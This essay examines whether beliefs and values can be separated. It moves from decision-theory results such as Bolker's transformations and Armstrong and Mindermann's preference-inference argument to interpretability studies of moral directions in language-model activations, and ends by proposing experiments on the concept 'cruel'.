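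The best-known argument for the model is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that it concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences never go in a circle. It also assumes that small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse those preferences, and that mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse them either. Such an agent behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility, and its utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. But the theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't show that we could work out an agent's beliefs from its choices.

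### Trading probability against utility

The gardener's neighbour also grows tomatoes. She thinks the probability of frost is 2/3, but whatever happens on a frosty night matters only half as much to her.

| | Utility if frost | Utility if no frost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener covers | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Gardener leaves | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Neighbour covers | 4 | 2 | 3⅓ |
| Neighbour leaves | 0 | 6 | 2 |

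The neighbour's expected utility is two-thirds of the gardener's for every act, so the two women will always make the same choices, although they have different beliefs and values. Taylor, who takes the idea from the AI researcher Abram Demski, uses examples like this to argue that we can move information from an agent's beliefs to its values and back.

In general, we can multiply the probability of each state w by a positive number f(w) and divide the utilities in that state by the same number. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then leaves every product of probability and utility changed by the same factor. Here f is 2 for frost and 1 for no frost.

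Offering the women bets on the weather may not reveal their beliefs. If a pound also matters half as much to the neighbour on a frosty night, they will accept the same bets. Giving them new evidence doesn't help either, since a forecast would multiply each woman's odds of frost by the same factor. We could ask them how likely a frost is, but we would be assuming that they know what they believe and answer honestly.

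Leonard Savage's version of decision theory avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. This assumption is often unrealistic, since illness may change how much money is worth to someone. It also requires us to decide what counts as the same outcome. Suppose a trader is indifferent between getting a dollar if the Bank of Japan raises interest rates and getting a dollar if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she thinks the two events equally likely. But if a dollar will buy 100 yen after a rise and 200 yen otherwise, she is also indifferent between getting 100 yen after a rise and getting 200 yen otherwise. If a *yen* is worth the same to her either way, she must think a rise twice as likely as no rise.

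### Jeffrey and Bolker's transformations

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that ties probability and utility together even more closely, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) illustrates the theory with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends." The swimmer might or might not get cramp, so the value of the swim is the average of the values of swimming with and without cramp, weighted by how likely each is if the swim takes place. The value of swimming with cramp depends in turn on further probabilities, such as that of drowning. In Bolker's version we can always divide a proposition further, so we never reach an outcome whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

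Bolker proved that a second pair of functions, P′ and V′, represents the same preferences as P and V exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

and three conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the preferences from being reversed;
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that has to be true, so that T still has a probability of 1;
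- cV(X) + d > 0 for every proposition X that could be true, so that its probability stays positive.

If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero point and unit of the value scale change. With any other c, the new probabilities depend partly on what the agent wants.

Demski's post *Probability is real and value is complex* describes a walker at a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The walker thinks the two worlds equally likely and doesn't yet know which path to take. The table shows what happens if we set a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1.

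| Path and destination | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path (city) | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Left World, right path (bandits) | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Right World, left path (swamp) | 1/4 | −1/2 | 3/16 | −2/3 |
| Right World, right path (village) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 2/5 |

On the original numbers, the left path is worth 1/4 and the right path is worth −1/4. On the new numbers, the left path is worth 2/9 and the right path is worth −2/7. The walker goes left either way. The choice of path is no evidence about which world the walker is in on the original numbers, but on the new ones, taking the left path raises the probability of Left World from 1/2 to 2/3.

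A reader of the post asked how a choice could be correlated with a hidden fact like this. Demski agreed that it was strange but thought that axioms like Savage's were "cheating to rule it out". Another reader preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes and derive probabilities from standards for coherent belief before introducing utilities. This is a sensible way to separate probabilities from utilities, but it relies on more than the walker's preferences.

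Broome explains that Jeffrey's theory narrows down an agent's probabilities less than other theories do because it uses less information. The other theories use the agent's preferences about all sorts of gambles, including impossible ones, such as having fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's theory uses only preferences that fit the agent's actual beliefs about how the world works. However, if V has neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique.

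### Inferring goals from behaviour

An observer who knows what an agent wants can learn a lot about its beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that shows how. Suppose a medical AI system tries to cure as many patients as possible. One treatment works only on patients with a hidden condition, and the other only on patients without it. Experimenters vary the probability of the condition and tell the system each value. If the system switches to the first treatment when the probability reaches 1/4, it must expect that treatment to be three times as effective as the second on the patients each one suits. By repeating such tests, experimenters can recover a causal model of everything that affects the agent's success, as long as the agent chooses almost perfectly in each new situation.

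Observers who see the agent in only one environment learn much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical system that has learned exactly what each treatment does to its patients. We want to use it on new patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two causal models fit everything the system has seen. In one, the first treatment would succeed with 20% of the new patients and the second with 80%, while in the other the figures are 80% and 40%. We can't tell which model the system uses, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose, even though we know its goal. Bellot and colleagues also prove that we can't infer from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

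These results assume that the agent chooses well, but people often don't. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and weaknesses. The person's policy π, the rule for what they do in every situation, is then p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help.

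Suppose a man says he wants to give up smoking but smokes twenty cigarettes a day. At least four explanations fit everything he does:

- He wants to be healthy, but his planner gives in to cravings.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and his planner is perfectly rational.
- He wants to avoid doing exactly what he does, but his planner always picks the worst action.
- He wants nothing, and his planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he wanted.

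In fact any reward function fits any policy, because there is always some planner that turns the one into the other.

Preferring the simplest explanation probably wouldn't lead us to the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward function. We can compute the man's policy from any pair that fits his behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But we can build each of the last three explanations from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The first is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong his cravings are and when he gives in to them.

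Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step only with informal arguments, but they also give an argument that doesn't depend on it. We can reverse any reward function and add an instruction to the planner that undoes the reversal. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. So even if the simplest explanation were that the man wants to be healthy, an explanation in which he wants to be ill would be almost as simple.

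The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that made the right explanation the shortest, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's is-ought gap, but the comparison is loose, because whether the man wants to be healthy is a question of fact, even if an observer can't answer it from his behaviour.

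### Desires as beliefs about what is good

Another way to merge the two functions is to treat desires as beliefs about what is good. If a rational agent wanted things exactly as much as it believed they were good, its beliefs would determine its values. The philosopher David Lewis argued against this "Desire-as-Belief" thesis in *Desire as belief* (1988) and defended the Humean view that "we are moved entirely by desire".

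If we measure desirability from 0 to 1, the thesis is that V(A) = P(A is good). Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set out a simple version of an argument that Lewis gave in a later paper:

1. The equation holds for a rational agent both before and after she learns something.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is.
3. Therefore, learning that A is true can't change the probability that A is good.
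4. But learning something else can create a connection between the two, so that step 3 no longer holds.

Suppose Ruth assigns probability ½ to the claim that she will visit her aunt and ½ to the claim that visiting would be good, and treats the two as independent. She then learns that at least one of the claims is true. This rules out one of four equally likely combinations, so the probability that visiting would be good rises to 2/3. But it is good in only one of the two remaining combinations in which she visits, so learning that she was going to visit would lower the probability to ½, which contradicts step 3.

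Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2. In the standard version of Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a visit measures how welcome the news of it would be, and the visit is no longer news once Ruth knows she will go. They still think the simple thesis is false, because it allows only two levels of goodness. They defend an alternative from Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), on which a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. If Ruth thinks a visit is equally likely to have a goodness of 2 or 10, she should desire it to degree 6. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this is consistent with decision theory if the content of claims about value can change as the agent's beliefs do.

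*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) points out a further complication. Several pairs of P and V represent the same agent equally well, so the Desire-as-Belief equation might hold for one pair and fail for another. Its truth would then depend partly on our choice of scale, as the truth of "water freezes at 0 degrees" does.

Even a successful version of the thesis wouldn't show that a desire is the same state as a belief about goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson treat the thesis as a requirement of rationality, which real people often violate. A system that believed cruelty was bad and didn't mind it could therefore exist, though it would be irrational by that standard.

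### Values in the choice of a theory

Hilary Putnam argued that forming beliefs requires values such as simplicity and coherence, which are different in kind from wants. His main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* is a theory of gravity that Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. Like Einstein's theory, it predicted that gravity bends light, and it gave the right orbits for Mercury and the Moon. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them. Putnam thought they relied on judgements of simplicity and plausibility, and he argued that all attempts to replace such judgements with a rule had failed. Rudolf Carnap, for example, tried to reduce the choice of theories to an algorithm but could manage only simple problems, such as estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn.

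The same issue arises for an agent that learns by updating probabilities. Its *prior* is the probability function it starts with. For two theories H₁ and H₂ and some evidence E, Bayes's rule gives

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the last factor is 1, and the agent's preference between them depends entirely on its prior. Under one common proposal, a theory's prior is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits needed to state the theory. A theory that takes ten extra bits then starts out about a thousand times less likely. This builds into P both a preference for simplicity and a choice of language for measuring simplicity.

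One objection to calling a preference for simplicity a value is that the world determines whether it leads to accurate predictions. Putnam answers that we can't check this without relying on the same standards, since we use them to decide which records of past predictions to trust. He also notes in *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (1982) that calling a theory simple and coherent usually praises it, as calling a person courageous does. Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, defends the distinction between facts and values and denies that factual statements presuppose values. One reason to side with him is that people can use values to choose a theory that isn't about those values. For example, Einstein's equations describe gravity even if people choose them partly for their simplicity.

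If Putnam is right, no agent can form a world model without some values, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs moral ones. In the 1982 essay, Putnam claimed that cognitive values are "simply a part of our holistic conception of human flourishing". That may be true of people who value knowledge as part of a good life, but a paperclip maximiser could prefer simple theories solely because they help it find iron. Putnam later wrote that epistemic and ethical values are connected with different concerns.

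Practical values can also affect a world model because an agent with limited computing power has to choose what to model. The gardener needs a thermometer that is accurate near freezing, but it can be off by two degrees in a heatwave. Her values therefore influence which facts she knows. But somebody who wanted to kill her tomatoes by uncovering them on a frosty night would need the same thermometer, so opposite values can require the same model.

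### Behaviour and internal structure

The results about duality and planners limit what an observer can work out from an agent's choices, but they don't show that beliefs and values are mixed together inside the agent. Suppose a robot decides when to cover a gardener's tomatoes. One file in its program holds the probability of frost, which changes with the thermometer, and another holds a fixed table of utilities. A neighbour's robot might behave identically with different numbers in its files. Nobody could tell the robots apart by watching them, but a programmer could by reading the files. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a planner and a reward function, and deny only that behaviour reveals which ones.

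An agent can fit the standard model without having separate parts for beliefs and values. A third robot might have learned by trial and error that covering the tomatoes is worth 5 and leaving them is worth 3. Each number combines how likely a frost is with how much it matters, and the robot doesn't store the two separately. If the climate became warmer, it would have to relearn both numbers, whereas the first robot could just update the probability of frost. Whether an agent has distinct parts depends on its design, so some researchers propose building AI systems with separate modules.

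Philosophers also disagree about what P and U represent in a person. Constructivists think preferences are fundamental, and that probabilities are only a convenient way to summarise them. Realists think probabilities measure a real psychological state that helps to cause preferences. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* adds that even a "unique" probability function is unique only if we also fix the rule for combining it with utilities. For example, we could replace every probability p with q = 9p + 1 and rank acts by the sum of (q − 1)U instead of pU. The ranking would be the same, but a belief of strength ½ would have the number 5.5. On a realist view, choosing between such descriptions requires evidence about how the person's mind works.

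None of these results depends on thick concepts, since the trade-off between probability and utility arises even with frosts and interest rates, which aren't evaluative. The results therefore don't support Inseparability. The formal model doesn't refute it either. We can describe an agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a joke having been cruel and has a utility function that ignores cruelty, but this assumes the agent can already tell which possible jokes would be cruel. McDowell doubted that an outsider could do that without grasping why people condemn cruelty.

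## How do language models represent evaluative content?

A programmer could learn what the gardeners' robots believe and want by reading their files. A language model has no labelled files, because its parameters are learned in training rather than written by hand. But anyone who has the parameters can record the numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence. Researchers have searched these numbers for patterns that distinguish good from bad.

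### Directions in a model's activations

A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer gives every token a list of numbers, called its activations. The list has 2,048 numbers in one small model and 8,192 in one large model, and we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often assume that a feature such as friendliness corresponds to a direction in this space, so that texts with more of the feature lie further along it.

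The simplest way to find such a direction is to take a *difference of means*. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and that they averaged (3, 5) over several sentences about kind acts and (0, 1) over several about cruel acts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

Another way to find a direction is to train a *linear probe*, a small classifier that computes w · x + b from a sentence's activations x. Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until the result is positive for one kind of sentence and negative for the other. The weights give the direction, which may differ somewhat from the difference of means.

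Researchers use these directions in several ways:

- *Projection* measures how far along d a sentence lies, by computing d · x. A sentence with activations (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- *Cosine similarity* compares two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.
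- *Steering* adds a multiple of d to the activations while the model is running. Adding 5d moves (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises its projection from 2 to 7.
- *Ablation* replaces x with x − (d · x)d, which removes whatever lies along d. This moves (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0.

Projection and probing show that we can read a feature from the activations, but the model might never use that feature. Steering and ablation test whether the model's answers depend on it.

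Steering along one direction also moves a point along any other direction that isn't at right angles to it. Moving a distance s along d changes the projection onto another direction e by s × cos(d, e). In the example, the direction (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with d, so adding 5d moves the point 3 units along (1, 0).

### A dimension of good and bad

In an early study of this kind, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to compute a moral score for phrases describing actions. BERT represents phrases as points in an embedding space, and they found that a single direction in this space, which they called a "moral direction", captured the score.

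Psychologists found something similar in people in the 1950s. Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on dozens of scales, such as soft–hard and fast–slow. The ratings depended mostly on three underlying dimensions: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. For example, someone who rates a word as soft will often rate it as kind too.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern inside language models. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated 360 words on 32 scales, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. They gave the same words to two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, in prompts that asked for such things as the word's definition or associations. They averaged the activations to get one point per word. To find the direction for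 a scale, they averaged the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and terrible.

The words' projections matched people's ratings fairly well. The correlation was above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Scales whose ratings were correlated in the survey also tended to have similar directions in the models.

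Kozlowski and Boutyline then measured how much of the variation among the 32 directions three dimensions could explain. If the directions had all been at right angles, any three dimensions would have explained about 9%. The best three explained more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. The most important dimension corresponded closely to good–bad in both the models and the survey. The other two matched the survey's dimensions less well when compared one by one, but the three together overlapped substantially with the survey's.

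Kozlowski and Boutyline also steered the models, for example by pushing the activations for the word "piano" towards beautiful and checking whether the model became more likely to call a piano soft than hard. The effect on each scale was roughly proportional to the cosine similarity between its direction and the one they had steered along. The steered activations necessarily shift in this proportion, but the model's answers didn't have to, especially since they changed only the activations for "piano" and not those at the point where the model gave its answer.

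These side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but steering also had only roughly a tenth of the effect on its target scale. The larger model seems harder to steer in any direction, so the smaller side effects may not mean that larger models represent different qualities more separately.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied the fixed table that gives each token its starting vector before a model's first layer. When they moved "winter" towards beautiful in this table, the model became more likely to call winter kind and less likely to call it cruel. The match with human ratings fell by about 20% when they applied a transformation that makes directions more independent. This suggests that the overlap between directions carries information about how people judge things, and isn't just a result of storing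 many features in a limited space.

However, asking whether winter is kind or cruel is a strange way to study cruelty. Winter has no motives, so people have little to judge it by except how much they like it. It is much less clear that beauty would affect a model's judgment of the man who pressed the dog's broken leg, because the model could use facts about the man's motive and the dog's pain.

### Morality, grammar and price

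In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether moral evaluation affects judgements where it should make no difference. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, ranging from a mass attack to donating a kidney to a stranger, and made four versions of each with increasingly bad grammar. The least grammatical version of the kidney sentence was "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". This gave 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently.

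They made another 68 sentences by adding an object to each of the 17 actions and varying the object's price across four levels. In one set, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which might be a $25 Casio or a Patek Philippe costing tens of thousands of dollars.

About 41 people rated the morality of each sentence in the grammar set from −10 to 10, and a similar number of other people rated its grammar. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so what a sentence described barely affected how people judged its grammar. It affected the grammar ratings of many models much more. For Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.46. It rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22.

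For price, the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was even higher, at 0.73. The model tended to rate the same sort of object as more valuable when it appeared beside a good deed. But the human comparison is weaker, because Cho and colleagues didn't ask people to estimate the prices. They report a correlation of 0.05 between moral ratings and the objects' retail prices, which only confirms that they had paired actions and objects evenly. The model was certainly wrong about what things cost, but people who don't know much about watches might also guess a slightly higher price for one on a nurse's wrist than for one at a crime scene.

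Morality influenced Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings more than grammar influenced its moral ratings. The model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and were almost unrelated to grammar or price. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.45 with their moral ratings. Cho and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise because developers emphasize morality more in training.

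### Which models mix them up

Cho and colleagues tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer. They found the grammar effect in most open-weight models but not in the large closed ones. The table gives some of their results. Its grammar column uses people's moral ratings, and its first price column uses the model's own ratings.

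| Model | Open or closed | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Open | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
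| GPT-OSS 120B | Open | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Whether a model is open doesn't explain these differences very well. GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 are open and do about as well as the best closed models, while GPT-3.5 is closed and mixes morality into both its grammar and price ratings. Parameter count alone doesn't explain them either, since it had almost no correlation with the size of either effect. The models that keep morality out of their price ratings are mostly the ones that estimate prices accurately. A model that can't distinguish an expensive watch from a cheap one may base its price rating on whatever else in the sentence seems good or bad.

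When Cho and colleagues retested models and asked them to reason step by step before giving a rating, the grammar effect disappeared in all 11 models that had shown a clear one. The price effect disappeared in 15 of 19 models, though not in Qwen2.5 7B. Adding definitions to the prompt, for example that grammar doesn't depend on whether a sentence's meaning is plausible, helped less. Adding a few examples of correct ratings hardly helped, and it often made the grammar effect stronger.

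Most of these models can separate grammar from morality when they work through the question, so their quick answers don't reliably show what they can distinguish. A tired teacher might similarly give a higher mark to an essay whose opinions he shares, then correct the mark when he counts the mistakes.

Cho and colleagues suspect that even the best closed models still mix different kinds of value internally, such as moral and grammatical value, and correct for it later. They couldn't inspect those models' activations, so they used separate models from OpenAI and Google that turn a text into a single list of numbers. In OpenAI's model, projections onto a "grammatical" direction had a correlation of 0.68 with people's moral ratings. But the same projections had a correlation of only 0.14 with people's grammar ratings, so the direction may have been a bad measure of grammar. These results are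 weak evidence about what happens inside a model like GPT-5.4.

### Morality or pleasantness

Moral acts are usually pleasant to read about and immoral ones unpleasant, so the models might have been responding to pleasantness. To check this, Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral sentences about pleasant and unpleasant things, such as the first warm day after a long winter and a dead rat behind a cupboard. They then varied the grammar and the prices as before.

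Pleasantness had little effect on grammar ratings. Across the 11 models that had shown the grammar effect, the average correlation was 0.18 for pleasantness and 0.37 for morality, and only one model showed a clear effect of pleasantness.

The results for price were mixed. Pleasantness had a clear effect in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, price ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with pleasantness and 0.73 with morality. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlations were 0.06 with pleasantness and 0.89 with morality. Apparently, Qwen's price ratings rose in any agreeable setting, while OLMo's depended on the morality of what people did.

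Another test separated pleasantness from morality within the same sentence. In one example, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after an old man who overpaid to return the extra money. In the matching sentence, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the extra money. Pleasantness and morality were still correlated across the whole set, but less closely than before. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral ratings still predicted grammar and price ratings after Cho and colleagues adjusted for pleasantness, with correlations of 0.30 for grammar and 0.46 for price.

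They conclude that the effect comes from moral value specifically. That conclusion is reasonable for grammar but too strong for price, because several models clearly responded to pleasantness when nothing moral was at stake. The morality and pleasantness ratings in the last test also came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, not from people.

### Flipping the moral direction

Cho and colleagues also examined the activations of several open models. They computed a moral direction by subtracting the average activations for 48 sentences about harmful acts from those for 48 sentences about virtuous ones, and computed directions for grammar and price in a similar way. On other data, projections onto the moral direction matched people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and were unrelated to judgements about the sizes of animals or the temperatures of American states.

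At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' projections onto the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. This was the highest correlation at any layer, so it overstates the typical overlap. The overlap also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on later training to behave well. Cho and colleagues think one cause may be that people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike.

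The results for price don't fit this explanation neatly. Morally better sentences had higher projections onto the price direction in some early layers but much lower ones in the middle layers, where the correlation reached −0.80 in Qwen2.5 7B. If the model had one general direction for everything good, the correlation should not change sign.

To find out whether the moral direction affected the other ratings, they tried ablating it. Ordinary ablation didn't reliably change even the model's moral ratings, so they subtracted twice as much:

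x′ = x − 2(d · x)d

This reverses the moral content along d rather than removing it. In the earlier example, (2, 1) would move to (−0.4, −2.2), and its projection onto d would change from 2 to −2.

After this change, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings and people's ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68, as we would expect. But the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most effective layer. Its grammar ratings improved too, and its answers about animals and the weather didn't change. Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models.

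This is good evidence that the moral direction influences judgements about grammar and price, but not that it contains all of a model's moral information. If it did, reversing it should have reversed the model's moral ratings, but they still agreed with people's fairly well. Reversing it should also have made the model overvalue objects that appeared beside wrongdoing by about as much as it had undervalued them before, so its price ratings would have been no more accurate. The model probably also stores moral information elsewhere, as Cho and colleagues suggest it may, and the reversed part cancelled some of that information's effect.

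### Six kinds of moral content

Thick concepts are more specific than "moral" and "immoral". In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether models distinguish between six areas of morality: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of the concerns that moral judgement draws on.

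For each area, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair had moral content from that area, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. The probes classified nearly all the test sentences correctly, though there were only 16 for each area.

Reblitz-Richardson found that the six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. The similarity would have been near 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and near 0 if it treated the six areas as unrelated. If each direction is the sum of a part common to all six and a part of its own, and all these parts are at right angles, the common part would account for about a quarter of each direction's squared length.

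For comparison, the average cosine similarity was only 0.013 between the directions of six non-moral probes, which detected sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The moral directions were therefore much more similar to each other than the directions for an arbitrary set of concepts.

These numbers depend on the choice of neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson used one set of neutral sentences for six non-moral concepts, the average rose to 0.53, above the moral figure, because each direction then partly measured how sentences differed from that shared set. The main comparison avoids this by pairing each sentence with its own neutral sentence.

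The shared part appeared very early in pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of the model from different stages, so Reblitz-Richardson could repeat the measurement on each one.

| Training steps | Average cosine similarity | Average accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

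The model had therefore developed a common moral direction from predicting text, before anyone trained it to be helpful or harmless. The directions then moved slightly further apart. A version with about 7 billion parameters gave similar results, with averages between 0.19 and 0.24. But all the models came from the same family and learned from similar text, so other models might differ.

It is unclear whether the shared part is about morality. Sentences about betrayal and degradation are usually more emotional than their neutral partners, and the probes might have detected that difference. The non-moral comparison included sentiment, but one emotional concept can't show whether different emotional subjects share a direction. A better comparison would use six kinds of emotional but non-moral sentences, perhaps about storms, illness, lost games and rotten food. Reblitz-Richardson describes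 the question as open and names a similar test that would help answer it.

Even if the shared part is moral, it may not be evaluative, because the probes separated moral sentences from neutral ones rather than good acts from bad ones. Their shared direction might represent something like "this concerns right and wrong", which is true of both keeping a promise and breaking one. Cho and colleagues' moral direction is closer to an evaluation because they found it by comparing virtuous acts with harmful ones.

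Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the model builds its representations of moral conflicts from simpler ones. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. If the direction for such conflicts were just a combination of the care and authority directions, it would lie entirely in the plane that contains them. On average, only about 9% of its squared length lay in that plane, compared with about 4% for planes defined by two unrelated areas.

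Much of this difference may reflect style, since the sentences about conflicts told short stories while those about single areas were plain statements. That explanation is simpler than the idea that some moral concepts can't be broken into parts. Most of what is new in the model's representation of the conflict may also have nothing to do with morality.

### Shared directions and "cruel"

An overlap between the directions for two thick concepts does not show that both contain a thin one, because we would expect the overlap on several views. Most Separabilists think "cruel" and "rude" both contain "bad", so their directions should have something in common. On Harcourt and Thomas's view, cruelty and rudeness are both ways of being bad, and we would expect a model to represent them as similar in that respect. On Väyrynen's view, the disapproval comes from how people use the words, and a model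 that learns from their writing would pick up that association too.

We can also divide any direction in two without learning anything about the concept. Let c be a direction for "cruel" and let g be a direction for "bad" with a length of 1. Then

c = (g · c)g + r,

where r is whatever is left over and lies at right angles to g. This works for any two directions, including those for "cruel" and "Tuesday". For the division to support Separability, r would have to represent something like the descriptive part of cruelty, and the arithmetic gives us no reason to think it does.

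None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell cruel acts from merely painful ones. Cho and colleagues came closest, finding that the better models can judge grammar or price without letting morality affect the result. But grammar and price have their own standards, so people can count the mistakes in a sentence or look up what a watch costs without a view about right and wrong. Hare and McDowell disagreed about whether anyone needs such a view to tell a cruel punishment from a strict one, so success with grammar and price doesn't settle what a model would have to do to apply "cruel".

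## What would show that a model's descriptive and evaluative content are separable?

Researchers could test whether a model needs evaluation to apply "cruel" by removing its representations of good and bad and checking whether it can still pick out cruel acts. They could also change the evaluation attached to a word such as "frugal" and see whether the model then treats it as "stingy". Methods for both experiments already exist, but researchers have mostly used them for other purposes, such as removing information about gender from biographies or making a model's answers less toxic.

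### Removing the evaluation

The first experiment needs a few hundred short descriptions of harmful acts, where "harmful" just means causing pain, injury or distress. Some of the acts should be cruel, like the father's locking his son in the cellar, and others merely harmful, like a nurse's re-breaking a badly set arm. The descriptions must avoid thick words. "He locked his son in the dark cellar from eight in the evening until seven the next morning, because the boy had broken a cup" is plain enough, but "he punished his son savagely" is not. Experimenters would then:

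1. use other sentences to find the directions that separate good from bad in the model's activations;
2. erase those directions while the model reads the descriptions;
3. ask the model which acts are cruel, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy before the erasure.

*LIBERTy* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to estimate how much a concept, such as a symptom, influences a model's diagnosis.

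If the model still sorts the acts well, that favours Descriptive Equivalence, because the model is apparently using a non-evaluative pattern that fits the cruel acts. Hare would expect this result. Inseparabilists would expect the model to fail, but so would Elstein and Hurka, whose analysis of "cruel" requires judging what counts as an evil, which the model could no longer do. So if the model fails, we can't tell whether the concept is a fusion or a compound with an evaluation inside its description.

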